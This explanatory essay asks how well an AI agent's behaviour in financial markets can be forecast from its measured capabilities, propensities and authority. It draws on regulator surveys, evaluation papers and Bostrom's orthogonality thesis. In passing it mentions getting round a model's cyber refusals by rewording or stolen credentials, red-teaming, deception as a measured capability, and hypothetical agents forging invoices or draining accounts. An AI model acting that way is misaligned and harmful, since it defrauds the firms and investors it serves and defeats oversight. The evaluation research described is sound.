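# Predicting how highly capable AI systems will behave in the economy from what they can do

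## What is being predicted, and from what

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps through tools, accounts or software, whereas a text generator only answers a prompt. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) describes agents as able to plan, decide, carry out tasks and adapt, working towards goals set for them. Businesses now use agents to write software, answer customers and, less often, move money. People who rely on markets where agents buy, sell, pay and advise have reason to ask how the agents will behave there. The most readily available information is usually about what agents can do.

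Suppose a manufacturing company keeps £10 million of spare cash in a money market fund, which lends for short periods to banks and governments and normally lets investors withdraw their money the same day. The company has an AI agent decide each day whether to hold or withdraw. The agent's makers know it can read the company's accounts, forecast interest rates and execute transfers. What will the agent do if a large borrower misses a payment and other investors start to leave the fund, knowing that whoever leaves late may have to wait or take a loss?

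An agent's abilities don't determine whether it will withdraw or hold. An agent that can withdraw can also hold, and two agents with identical test scores could make different choices that morning. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has raised the same worry in general terms. According to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, a digest of a German newspaper report, the committee sees ensuring that increasingly autonomous models behave as reliably as intended as a central challenge, especially when they can start actions without a human.

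### Ability, tendency and permission

Capability is what a system would succeed at if it tried, with given tools and resources. The definition includes tools and resources because results change with them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do, and asks evaluators to specify the system's version and settings, auxiliary tools, computing budget and means of access. A cash agent with a live feed of the fund's holdings has capabilities that the same model lacks without the feed. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that firms using AI for cyber defence have found that they get their value less from the model than from its "harness", the tools, data, workflows and controls around it.

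Test performance is evidence of capability, but it can overstate or understate what a system can do. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators against confusing the quality they care about with the number they use to measure it. The cash agent's makers care about whether it manages cash well. If they score it on how accurately it forecasts rates over 500 past days, it could score very well without ever facing a day when the fund refused to pay out. If it scores poorly, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it clumsy instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a system to perform as well as it can, and weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is.

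Propensity is what a system tends to do in a given kind of situation, when it could do otherwise. Deception is a useful case because Carro and colleagues list it among the capabilities that researchers evaluate. Whether a system can mislead a person when a tester asks it to is a question of capability. How often it misleads people when nobody has asked is a question of propensity. For the cash agent, the propensity that matters is its tendency to hold or to run when the fund is in trouble. (The relation between capability and propensity also has formal models, which need a treatment of their own.)

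Authority is narrower than capability in most firms today. It covers the actions that a deployer permits a system to take and that the system is technically able to take where it is deployed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a financial regulator, noted in October 2026 that agents can already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). Yet JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). The cash agent might be able to empty the company's account but have authority only to send a recommendation to the treasurer.

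An embedded system is a deployed system whose continued operation other people, firms or systems depend on. (Engineers also use the term for a computer built into a machine, which is a different idea.) The cash agent becomes embedded when the payroll department stops keeping its own reserve because the agent has always had the money ready by Friday. Switching the agent off then harms people who never chose to use it. A system can become embedded without having wide authority. A program that only matches invoices to payments, and cannot move any money, may still bring a company to a halt if it stops.

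In late 2025, people from regulated firms told the Bank of England that the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex systems (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes. If they are right, we can't skip these distinctions by inspecting the model, and a forecast about the cash agent has to rest mostly on what people have seen it do and what they have allowed it to do.

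### Four meanings of "predict"

How good that forecast can be depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A modest aim is to identify which acts are impossible. If the company's payment software accepts only two destination accounts, the cash agent cannot send money to a third while that restriction holds, whatever its propensities. Claims of impossibility are weaker when they rest on an agent failing a test, because they depend on good elicitation and apply only to the version and tools tested. Members of an expert group convened by the Bank of England noted that suppliers change their models, often at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An agent may therefore become able to do something it could not do when tested.

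The company can also forecast an outcome without forecasting the actions that lead to it. An amateur playing a strong chess program can predict the result with near certainty but hardly any of the moves. Similarly, the company might predict that it will have enough money for wages on Friday, because the cash agent is good at keeping money available, without knowing whether the agent will hold or withdraw on Tuesday. This forecast is less certain than the chess one. The rules of chess define winning, whereas the company has to hope that the agent is pursuing what the company wants, which might be safety or the last hundredth of a per cent of interest. Even a skilled agent also can't withdraw the money if the fund stops paying everybody.

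The treasurer on the bad morning wants a more specific prediction of which act the agent will choose, given these accounts, this news and these instructions. Knowing that the agent can either hold or withdraw is little help in predicting which it will do. For that, the treasurer needs to know the agent's propensity in situations of this kind. Even a long history may be weak evidence of that propensity if all the records come from calm days.

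Predicting how a market of many agents will move is another separate problem. Suppose ten companies each hold £10 million in a fund, which keeps £30 million in cash and has lent out the rest for weeks at a time. Each company has an agent managing its cash that withdraws everything if the fund's cash drops below £25 million. When one company takes its money out to buy a machine, the fund's cash falls to £20 million. The other nine agents then try to withdraw £90 million together, and the fund has only £20 million to pay them.

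If eight of those nine agents had a trigger of £5 million instead, the purchase would again take the fund's cash to £20 million, one agent would leave, cash would fall to £10 million, and the withdrawals would stop. The agents have the same capabilities in both versions, and a tester who examined any one of them alone would find only a cautious rule. Forecasting whether a run will happen requires knowing how the triggers are spread across the agents and how each withdrawal changes what the others observe.

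The Bank of England is testing for this sort of "herding" by AI agents in trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Agents might react alike partly because firms use the same suppliers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models. Sharing a supplier doesn't establish that firms' agents share a trigger, since instructions and data differ from firm to firm. But members of the Bank's expert group thought that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could produce correlated failures between firms even where the underlying models differ.

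Whether we can predict the cash agent's behavior from what it can do may therefore have four different answers. Knowing its capabilities and authority could help us predict what it cannot do, but be much less useful for predicting what it will choose on the day. Even if we could reliably forecast that choice, we might still not know what will happen to the fund.

### How far agents are already in use

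Financial firms already use agents widely, but seldom let them make the final decision. The most detailed recent evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators asked only the 105 firms that completed the full survey about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators also asked how much the agents could do without a person. Their grades of autonomy are easy to apply to the cash agent, and a firm can appear in several rows because it may run several agents.

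| Grade of autonomy in the survey | Share of the 105 firms | What it would mean for the cash agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | It recommends, and the treasurer decides and transfers |
| Execution within predefined rules | 46% | It withdraws when the fund breaches a limit set in advance |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | It acts alone on small sums and asks before large ones |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | It decides and transfers with little human involvement at the time |

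The 2% in the bottom row is about two of the 105 firms, so it is better evidence that such agents exist than of how common they are. DIGIT reports that, even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities close to the cash agent's tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Still, *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, found firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

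Firms depend on AI systems more than the authority they give those systems would suggest. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material, and the three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. According to HeadTopics, firms do not yet regard AI as business-critical overall, but even a system that only gives advice can be hard to do without, or can depend on a supplier that is hard to replace.

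These figures cover only the firms that chose to answer, and those firms reported on themselves. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while the survey was open that participation was voluntary. The respondents and the questions changed between 2024 and this survey, so the rise from 75% to 86% may not reflect steady growth, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the whole sector. A percentage of firms also counts a small broker the same as a global bank. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most weight in the data held 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the highly material ones, so a change of policy at one or two of them could matter more than the same change at fifty others.

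Other surveys give rather different results. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found 30% using agents and 25% piloting them, as 香港01 reported in *代理型AI席捲金融業*. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The contrast with 2% in the UK is partly due to how autonomy is defined, since an agent that executes within fixed rules has some autonomy. But the three higher grades in the UK survey together cover at most 70% of respondents, or about 88% of the firms with agents, which is still below 93%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answered and how they understood the question.

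The UK survey would not have included the manufacturing company with the cash agent, because that company is a customer of the financial system, not a regulated firm within it. The evidence for companies like that is thinner. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Of these, 21% said that their organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, and 19% said that agents sign and execute contracts. EY is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, and its figures, like the regulators', mainly concern what organisations allow. EY also asked what had gone wrong, and 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that needed intervention or repair. That count includes mistakes caught before they had any effect, and EY did not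 measure how serious the others were.

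## Capability and propensity as predictors

Limits on an agent's authority hold only while someone maintains them. A limit on its capability would be more reassuring, because nobody could lift it by changing a setting. If the cash agent cannot forge an invoice that would fool a bank, the treasurer can predict, without knowing its propensities, that it will not cheat the bank in that way. Inferring that a system will not do what it cannot do is the simplest way to predict behaviour from capability, and it works if the system is weak enough.

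### What "it cannot, so it will not" assumes

The evidence for the argument is usually a failed test. Suppose testers ask the cash agent to forge fifty invoices, and a checker spots every one. To conclude that the agent will not pass off a forged invoice once the company deploys it, the testers must also accept these claims:

- The test brought out everything the system can do at this task.
- Tools or training that arrive later will not add the missing ability.
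- Deployment will not supply help that the test withheld.

Even if all of them are true, the conclusion covers only successful forgery. An agent that forges badly may still try, and a clumsy forgery could lead the bank to freeze the company's account.

Whether a test reveals everything a system can do depends partly on how the testers ask. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability, so anyone who reports one already relies on a theory of how ability produces answers. The usual theory comes from exams for people and treats a score as true ability plus random error, which cancels out over many questions. But the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding instructions can bias a language model's results consistently in one direction, and repeating the same test does not remove that bias. Benchmarks hide the problem because they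 normally word each question only one way. Testers can average over several wordings to get a typical score, but showing that a model can't do something is harder, because a single wording that works refutes the claim.

A bad score may also reflect a habit that has little to do with ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions. Davinci-002, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, answered only 15.7% correctly. It had not been trained to follow instructions, and it frequently repeated the question instead of answering it. Its score may therefore understate what it could do with a little further training.

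A test can also miss rare successes. An agent that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all fifty forgeries in the test, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in a thousand attempts in use. Even if an agent fails all fifty, its true success rate could be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Testers cannot measure some abilities directly. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a system might be able to work out how to make a harmful chemical but never show this ability, because no ethically acceptable test would bring it out. They suggest testing the system on harmless tasks that are difficult in the same ways and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. The hard part is showing that the harmless and dangerous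 tasks are difficult in the same ways.

The claim that nothing added later will help looks weakest for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, but that models that work through a problem in steps before answering did clearly better at logic, quantitative problems and picking out relevant information. Even models with 7 billion parameters that were trained on a stronger model's output showed this improvement. A company that found a small model unable to plan a fraud would therefore need to test it again after such training. A model must be larger to hold more knowledge, but a search tool can supply a good deal of what it lacks without any training.

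Deployment can also break a hard task into easy ones. Suppose forging a convincing invoice takes ten steps and the cash agent gets each one right 90% of the time, so it completes all ten about 35% of the time. If an unsuspecting clerk checks each step and sends back any that seem wrong, the success rate could come close to 100%, even though the agent is no better at any single step. Zhou and colleagues describe the same effect in benchmarks. Combining ten simple sums into one question, and marking it right only if all ten are right, makes the question harder without requiring better arithmetic. An agent can therefore fail a test of a whole task even when it can usually do each step.

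Testers can still defend a claim that a system is unable to do a task if its performance falls very far short, or if something outside the system, such as a restriction in the payment software, stops it from doing the task. They can also repeat the test whenever the model or its tools change.

### Once the ability is present

The argument cannot be used to predict how a system that passes the test will behave. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its framework for dangerous capabilities, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In August, Reuters had reported OpenAI's statement that it could not rule that level out. That statement had already weakened any claim of inability, and after the September designation nobody could reassure a bank that Astra lacked the skill to attack its network.

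Reassurance has to come from safeguards instead. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and that the publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. Refusing is a propensity, and a restricted list of users is a limit on access. Neither removes the ability, so a user might still reach it by finding a wording that gets round the refusal or by stealing a tester's password. The designation also doesn't measure how often Astra would attack if it had the chance. A bank can learn from it that an attack is possible, but needs a different kind of evidence to estimate how likely one is.

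Sometimes nobody knows whether a model has an ability because the tests don't include hard enough tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

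Arguing that a system won't do something because it can't requires an upper bound on what it can do, and METR's figure for Mythos is a lower bound. Suppose that emptying the company's account unnoticed would take a skilled person 40 hours. METR's figure doesn't establish whether Mythos could do it. Even a precise time horizon would not be an upper bound, since a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks will presumably complete some longer ones.

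### Predicting success from a capability profile

Many systems succeed at a task some of the time, and psychologists who design exams have a formula for how often. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and a sets how sharply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a system has an 88% chance of success if its ability is two units above the difficulty and a 12% chance if it is two units below.

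Testers who conclude that a system can't do a task can be somewhat wrong about future tools and still be right about the system, but only if the task's difficulty is well above the system's ability. If a is 1.5 in the formula, a system of ability 2 succeeds at a task of difficulty 6 about 0.25% of the time. If a new tool raises its ability to 3, it succeeds about 1.1% of the time, which is more than four times as often but still rare. The same improvement would take a system that started at 5 from 18% to 50%.

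Forecasting success on a new task requires knowing its difficulty before any system has tried it. Exam designers usually estimate difficulty from how a group of people performed, so the estimate depends on that group. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model uses the guides to rate each question on all 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five human raters. Once a system has answered the questions, the researchers find the level on each scale at which its success rate falls to one half. These 18 levels make up the system's capability profile.

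Profiles can explain puzzling percentage scores. In a later version published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) examined a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters on several benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 13.3% on the hard portion of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. GSM8K questions typically demand 2 or less on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easier olympiad problems. GPQA demands less reasoning than those problems, but it also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

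Benchmark labels can mislead a buyer. Zhou and colleagues analysed 20 benchmarks and found none that tested the full range of what its designers claimed to measure without also testing other abilities. A test of medical calculation, for example, mainly measured whether a model could find what it needed in the information it was given. A company that chose an agent to manage its cash by a score in "financial reasoning" might be selecting for recall of accounting terms.

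Zhou and colleagues also used the demand levels to predict individual answers. For each model, they trained an "assessor", a small statistical program that takes a question's levels and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They judged the assessors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Using a model's average score as the forecast for every question also scores 0.5, because every question gets the same probability.

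| What was new to the assessor | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| The questions only | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On an unfamiliar benchmark, the assessor puts one pair in four in the wrong order, which is still far better than an average score can do. The figures in the table give more weight to the more accurate models. In the 2025 version's results for individual models, the drop on unfamiliar benchmarks came mainly from reasoning models, which lost 0.05 to 0.11, while the others lost 0.01 to 0.06. This is discouraging because the strongest systems now in use are reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to gaps in their questions, including a shortage of very hard ones, so a better set of questions might reverse some of it. The most capable model they tested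 was OpenAI's o1, which is nearly two years old.

A profile like this could help the treasurer forecast whether the cash agent will read a fund's accounts correctly or work out how much money the company needs by Friday. Both tasks have right answers, and an assessor predicts whether a system will find them, but it does not predict whether the agent will hold or withdraw.

### Capability and propensity as dispositions

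Voudouris and colleagues treat capability and propensity as dispositions, properties a thing has because of what it would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. An agent's tendency to run can likewise go unseen through a calm year.

Capability and propensity can be distinguished by the circumstances that make behaviour vary. A capability shows in how success changes as a task becomes more demanding, for instance when a fund's accounts get longer or its notes less clear. A propensity shows in how conduct changes with incentives, such as the size of a possible loss or what the instructions reward. Both have the form p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given the circumstances π and the system's own properties θ. To measure either, a tester keeps the system fixed, varies the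 circumstances and records how the probability changes. The tester doesn't need to understand how the system works inside, just as one can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing its chemistry.

For the cash agent, a tester might prepare a series of mornings that differ only in how much cash the fund has left, and run the agent many times on each. Suppose it withdraws in 5% of runs when the fund has £25 million and in 95% when the fund has £10 million. Runs at amounts in between would show the cash level at which the agent switches to withdrawing in most runs, and how abrupt the switch is. Repeating the test with instructions that penalise lost interest would show how much the company's wording changes that level.

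Testers more often look for propensities by red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a system misbehave. Red-teaming might find an unusual morning on which the cash agent pulls its money out of a healthy fund. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show what the agent does in the conditions it is likely to meet. Voudouris and colleagues object that such results come from a tiny and deliberately hostile sample of circumstances.

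Their own proposal depends on knowing which circumstances to vary. For a glass, the force of the blow is an obvious choice. For language models, they concede, no mature theory identifies the cues that most strongly elicit behavior such as deception. If news reports trigger a withdrawal, a tester who varied only the fund's cash could miss this. The proposal also assumes that the disposition is stable enough to measure, and an agent whose choices changed with every rewording might have no single threshold to find.

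### When too much and too little both fail

More ability never lowers the chance of success in the logistic model, but a stronger tendency, such as a greater willingness to take risks, can lower it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the $30 option is correct for a system that is supposed to maximise its expected winnings. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, even if both can calculate the averages correctly.

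Their model multiplies two logistic curves. One rises as the system gets enough of the tendency, and the other falls as it gets too much:

P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

In this formula, θ is the system's position on a scale from risk-seeking (negative) to risk-averse (positive). The system will probably succeed if θ lies between the limits l and u. The slope a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of this band, so narrower bands have steeper edges. The factor A equals 1/σ(a′r)², which makes the probability of success 1 at the middle of the band.

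For the question about the $10, $30 and $500, the band runs from −3 to 1 and a is 1. Half the band's width is 2, which makes a′ about 1.65 and A about 1.08. At θ = 0, the two curves have values of 0.993 and 0.839, and the probability of success is about 0.90. At θ = 2, the falling curve drops to 0.161, and the probability of success is about 0.17.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Probability of choosing the $30 option |
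|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

Capability is the same in every row, so an arithmetic test could not be used to distinguish these systems. The ordinary capability model is a special case of this one, in which no amount of a quality is too much. The upper limit u then goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes a constant 1, and only the rising curve remains.

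A band can only be defined relative to a correct answer, and people in a market may disagree about what that is. When the fund is in trouble, the company may be better off if its agent leaves early, while the other investors are better off if it stays. A risk aversion of 2 could therefore be inside the band for protecting the company but outside the band for keeping the fund open. The treasurer can use the same estimate of θ for either forecast, but has to specify whose success P refers to.

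### How much propensities add to a forecast

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies in twelve language models: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They generated about 350 questions for each tendency, kept them easy so that ability would seldom decide the answer, and had GPT-4.1 judge each question's band. Each model answered once without special instructions and again under seven prompts. The prompts for risk ranged from an absolute preference for certainty to an absolute preference for the largest possible gain.

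The models differed even without prompting. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of a scale from −3 to 3, while a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 1.10. Prompts could shift most of the models a long way. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the prompted level and the measured level was at least 0.9, although Nvidia's Nemotron reached only 0.12 for introversion. A treasurer who tests a model without the instructions it will have as a cash agent could therefore measure a quite different propensity from the one it will have in use.

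The propensity estimates are least convincing for models given no special instructions, which is the case where a deployer would most want to use them. Under the most extreme risk prompts in either direction, estimated propensity accounted fairly well for the answers of GPT-4o, Nemotron and two of the DeepSeek models, with pseudo-R² values between 0.65 and 0.83. On this measure of fit, zero means no improvement over a baseline. Without special instructions, the same four models had values between −0.03 and 0.12. This may be partly because a model with no strong bias gets most of the easy questions right, which leaves few errors for propensity to explain.

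The researchers then tested whether information about propensities improves the assessors' predictions. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. In half of them, the passage didn't contain the answer, and the right response was to say that it was missing. Ten models answered the questions under prompts that made the models diffident, neutral or overconfident. Some assessors received only the 18 capability demands of each question, and others also received its propensity demands. The extra information usually raised AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03. For an overconfident Gemma 3, a Google model, it rose from 0.815 to 0.864, but for an overconfident GPT-4o it fell from 0.633 to 0.627.

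Overconfidence can be expected to matter on questions without answers. For a harder test, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the assessors had already seen questions from the same benchmark, adding the propensity demands raised AUROC by only 0.0015, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). On benchmarks the assessors had not seen, it raised AUROC by 0.019, with improvements for ten of the twelve models. A result that strong would be rare if propensities carried no information (p = 0.0068). A plausible explanation is that an assessor can learn the quirks of a familiar benchmark and gains little from further information, but on an unfamiliar one it has to rely on information that transfers from other benchmarks.

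These gains are arguably small. An improvement of 0.019 means that the assessor puts about 19 more pairs in every thousand in the right order. But exams are a poor place to look for large effects, because their designers try to make the score depend on ability, and the correct answer is the same for bold and cautious candidates.

Capability may predict behavior much less well when a choice has more than one defensible answer. Suppose the cash agent has a 95% chance of understanding the fund's notice to investors. If it understands, it withdraws 80% of the time, and if it misunderstands, it holds. The chance of a withdrawal is then 76%. Raising comprehension to 99% increases that chance only to 79%. If comprehension stays at 95% but the agent withdraws only 20% of the time when it understands, the chance falls to 19%. These numbers are invented, and they show only that when ability is already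 high, a change in propensity can affect a forecast much more than a further gain in ability.

The tests' format is a more serious weakness than the size of the gains. Each item is a single question with a correct answer, and no money moves and no other agent reacts. By contrast, the cash agent works over months and might avoid a dilemma by withdrawing half the money or asking the treasurer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more, relative to capabilities, in long tasks and social settings, but they leave that to future work.

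There is also a gap between what the assessors used and what the treasurer needs. The assessors received the propensity demands of the questions, and learned from a model's other answers how it tended to cope with them. They did not receive the model's own measured θ. Their success is evidence that propensities affect results, but it doesn't directly show that a risk aversion measured on one set of questions will carry over to another set, let alone to a day's trading. (Whether answers to questionnaires match conduct at all is a separate issue, with its own experiments.)

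### A larger set of propensities

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues extended the list from four tendencies to 28. Several bear on the cash agent, including risk aversion, cooperativeness, conformity and temporal discounting (how quickly a reward loses value with delay). The battery provides a scoring guide for each tendency and 8,376 three-option questions set in high-risk situations such as financial advice and cybersecurity. The questions are spread unevenly, with 420 on cooperativeness but 48 on conformity, which could matter a great deal in a run on a fund.

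GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Exact matches were much more common for some tendencies than others, at 62.1% for cooperativeness and only 6.2% for psychopathy. Both models worked from the same guides, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that the materials are consistent. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of the correct bands.

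Setting a band's limit wrong by one level can change a prediction considerably. If the upper limit in the question about the $10, $30 and $500 were 2 instead of 1, the two-sided model would predict success 52% of the time at θ = 2, up from 17%. At θ = 0, the prediction would rise only from 90% to 99%. Errors in the bands change predictions most for systems near an edge, whose choices are also the hardest to guess.

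Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities, and they leave agents for later research. The treasurer could use the guides today to write test mornings for the cash agent, but would have to run the tests to find out how cautious it is.

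## Whether capability determines goals or consistency

Testing the cash agent on every kind of morning is slow, so it would help to forecast its behaviour from its capabilities alone. The treasurer could forecast a good deal this way if highly capable systems all tended towards the same goals, or if they at least pursued their goals more consistently than weak systems do.

### Predicting the result without the moves

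When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about an intelligence greater than a human's, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote, applies this idea to forecasting. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making those moves. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains.

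An observer's confidence that a strong chess program will win doesn't come from forecasts of its individual moves. Suppose an observer playing against Deep Blue gives a probability to each move it might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the observer has probably overlooked something good for Deep Blue, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue means the observer can expect to win sooner.

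Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires knowing that it is programmed to win. If its programmers had reversed the sign of its scoring, it would have searched just as skilfully for ways to lose, and an observer who knew only how well it searched would have wrongly predicted a win.

The cash agent's goal is less obvious than a chess program's. At 4.5% a year, £10 million earns about £1,230 a day in the fund. Suppose the agent sees a 1% chance that the fund will stop paying tomorrow, which would cost the company £100,000. If withdrawn cash earns nothing, the expected loss of £1,000 is less than the day's interest, so an agent that maximises expected money will leave the cash in the fund. An agent that minimises the chance of missing Friday's wages will withdraw it. Both agents could be excellent forecasters and agree about the 1%, and better forecasting would help each serve its own goal,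 but they would still disagree about what to do.

Arbital makes an exception for simple, closed problems with a known best play. Nobody can play noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, so a perfect player's moves are mostly predictable. Choosing between holding and withdrawing is almost that simple. A treasurer who knew the agent's goal and its estimate of the risk could easily calculate its choice, but knowing the goal is hard.

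### Why intelligence leaves the goal open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can infer very little about an agent's goals from its abilities. His "orthogonality thesis" is that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He then claims that a search for effective plans can serve any end. A planner needs some way to rank outcomes, but it could rank them by human welfare or by how many grains of sand it has counted on a beach.

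Bostrom also needs to show that nothing an intelligent system learns would force a particular goal on it. People are most likely to reject this premise, because a sufficiently clever system might discover what is morally right and be motivated by it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't depend on it. He argues that a system might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, might plan superbly without ever forming those beliefs, or might have nothing that resembles human beliefs and desires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered the man irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

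Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, which holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak one, which holds only that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. This distinction matters in a market. Somebody could build a skilled trading agent whose goal is to lose money, but it would soon run out of money or its owner would switch it off. The agents that remain in business will therefore have a narrower range of goals than the agents that could exist.

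A goal can also be possible but unlikely to result from training. In a footnote, Bostrom says his thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. He guesses that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be technically easier to build in than human values. That guess looks less secure now than in 2012, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers, rather than writing their goals as formulas.

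In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that models trained in this way are less likely to take a badly stated goal literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, on the grounds that its aim was to save lives and end suffering. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but understanding is a capability, and Bostrom's point is that a system can understand a value without acting on it. A chat reply is also weak evidence of what a model would do if it had control of a laboratory.

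Given the orthogonality thesis, the treasurer can't conclude that a more intelligent cash agent will care more about the company or about other investors in the fund. But the thesis doesn't make a strange goal likely either, because it only concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, not how probable each one is.

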